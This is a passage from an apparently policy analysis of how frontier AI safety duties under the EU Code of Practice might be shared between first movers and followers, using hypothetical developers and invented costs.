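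*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the provision "pretty broad ranging" and treats it as one reason the Code concentrates on the frontier. The provision is narrower than it looks in one respect, because the company must know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards. The Code assumes this knowledge for the company's own models and for any model where the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Alder can therefore use its first model as the reference for a smaller new one, but Birch doesn't have Alder's weights and will rarely be able to do the same with Alder's model. The provision mainly reduces work for companies that have already done it once, and hardly helps the fast followers who could save the most work.

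Van Arsdale and Frazier compare relative definitions of the frontier with the American system for generic drugs, which avoids this problem. A generic manufacturer doesn't need the original company's trial data because the Food and Drug Administration already holds it and can make the comparison itself. Europe's AI Office could do the same for Birch, using Alder's report and test results on file, without showing Birch any secrets. The drug system also divides duties sensibly, in that a generic manufacturer can skip most of the trials but must still run a clean factory and report side effects.

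Similarity should always be measured against the original reference model. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, ten successive one-point gains would take the score from 62 to 72 under the lighter treatment, without a full assessment.

### Duties that end automatically

The Code also contains a true lapse clause. Signatories must protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The argument for letting a duty lapse is most convincing here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, and the protection's only purpose was to keep the weights secret.

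Cedar's release of a model that scores 62 would exempt a model that scores 61, but not Alder's first model or Birch's, because the clause covers only inferior models and these two are equal to Cedar's. The clause doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths, so a developer might count a model as inferior on its general score even if it was better at biology. It would be safer to exempt a model only if the public model is at least as good at each dangerous skill.

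The same automatic rule would end filtering duties much too easily, since most people who use a hosted model never download a model themselves. Those duties should end only by a public decision. A regulator would name the capability and the duty, publish the evidence that the duty no longer reduces harm much, take comments, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Whoever wanted the duty to end would bear the burden of proof.

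The decision to end a duty should also state which of two reasons applies. Defences may have improved so much that the capability is no longer very dangerous, or a model without safeguards may have spread so widely that filters on other models achieve little, even though the capability is as dangerous as ever. In the second case, ending the duty might save companies money, but the government should spend more on defence, and nobody should describe the capability as safe.

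### One possible division of duties

Under a law that combined these ideas, the first developer to pass a danger threshold would investigate fully, using new tests and outside evaluators, and give the results to the regulator. A follower would repeat the established tests, look for unusual strengths and check for loss of control. Everyone who offers a dangerous model would keep safeguards in place until a public decision ended them.

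| Model | Duties to investigate | Duties to safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's first (month 0) | Full | Filters, monitoring, security for the weights, incident response |
| Birch (month 9) | Shorter, using Alder's tests | The same as Alder's |
| Alder's second (month 12) | Full, for what a model at 80 can do that one at 62 can't | Stronger where the tests find new dangers |
| Cedar (month 15) | Shorter, plus attempts to retrain the model for harm, all before publication | The same as Alder's on its own service; no public weights unless the dangerous ability is gone and stays gone |

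Alder's first model keeps its safeguards after month 12 for as long as Alder offers it.

Suppose that $4 million of the invented $6 million for a full set of duties pays for investigation. If a shorter investigation costs $1 million, Birch pays $3 million in all, or 1.5% of its yearly revenue. The same amount is 1% of Cedar's AI spending over three years, but the bigger burden for Cedar is that it may have to give up an open release. The law would treat Cedar more strictly than Birch at the same score because Birch can correct a mistake later.

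Being second now saves $3 million, which gives companies an incentive to let another company go first. A payment from followers to the first developer would weaken that incentive. If Birch were the only follower and paid Alder $1.5 million, each would end up spending $2.5 million on investigation. With more followers, each could pay less.

A developer that reuses another's tests also repeats any mistakes in them. If a full investigation has a 10% chance of missing some danger, two independent investigations would both miss it only 1% of the time. If Birch just repeats Alder's tests, the chance may stay close to 10%, and every later follower would have the same blind spot. This is a good reason for Birch to keep part of its testing open-ended and for the regulator to order a second full investigation occasionally.

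The regulator may also not know which developer is first, so the law has to cover internal use. Otherwise, if Alder keeps a model scoring 62 for its own staff, Birch will appear to be the leader at month 9 and will have to do a full investigation that Alder could have done nine months earlier.

All of this needs a regulator that can keep companies' secrets, compare models quickly and judge whether society has adapted. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If the office fell behind, it would leave followers waiting for a comparison or, to clear the queue, start accepting models as similar based on a few benchmark scores.
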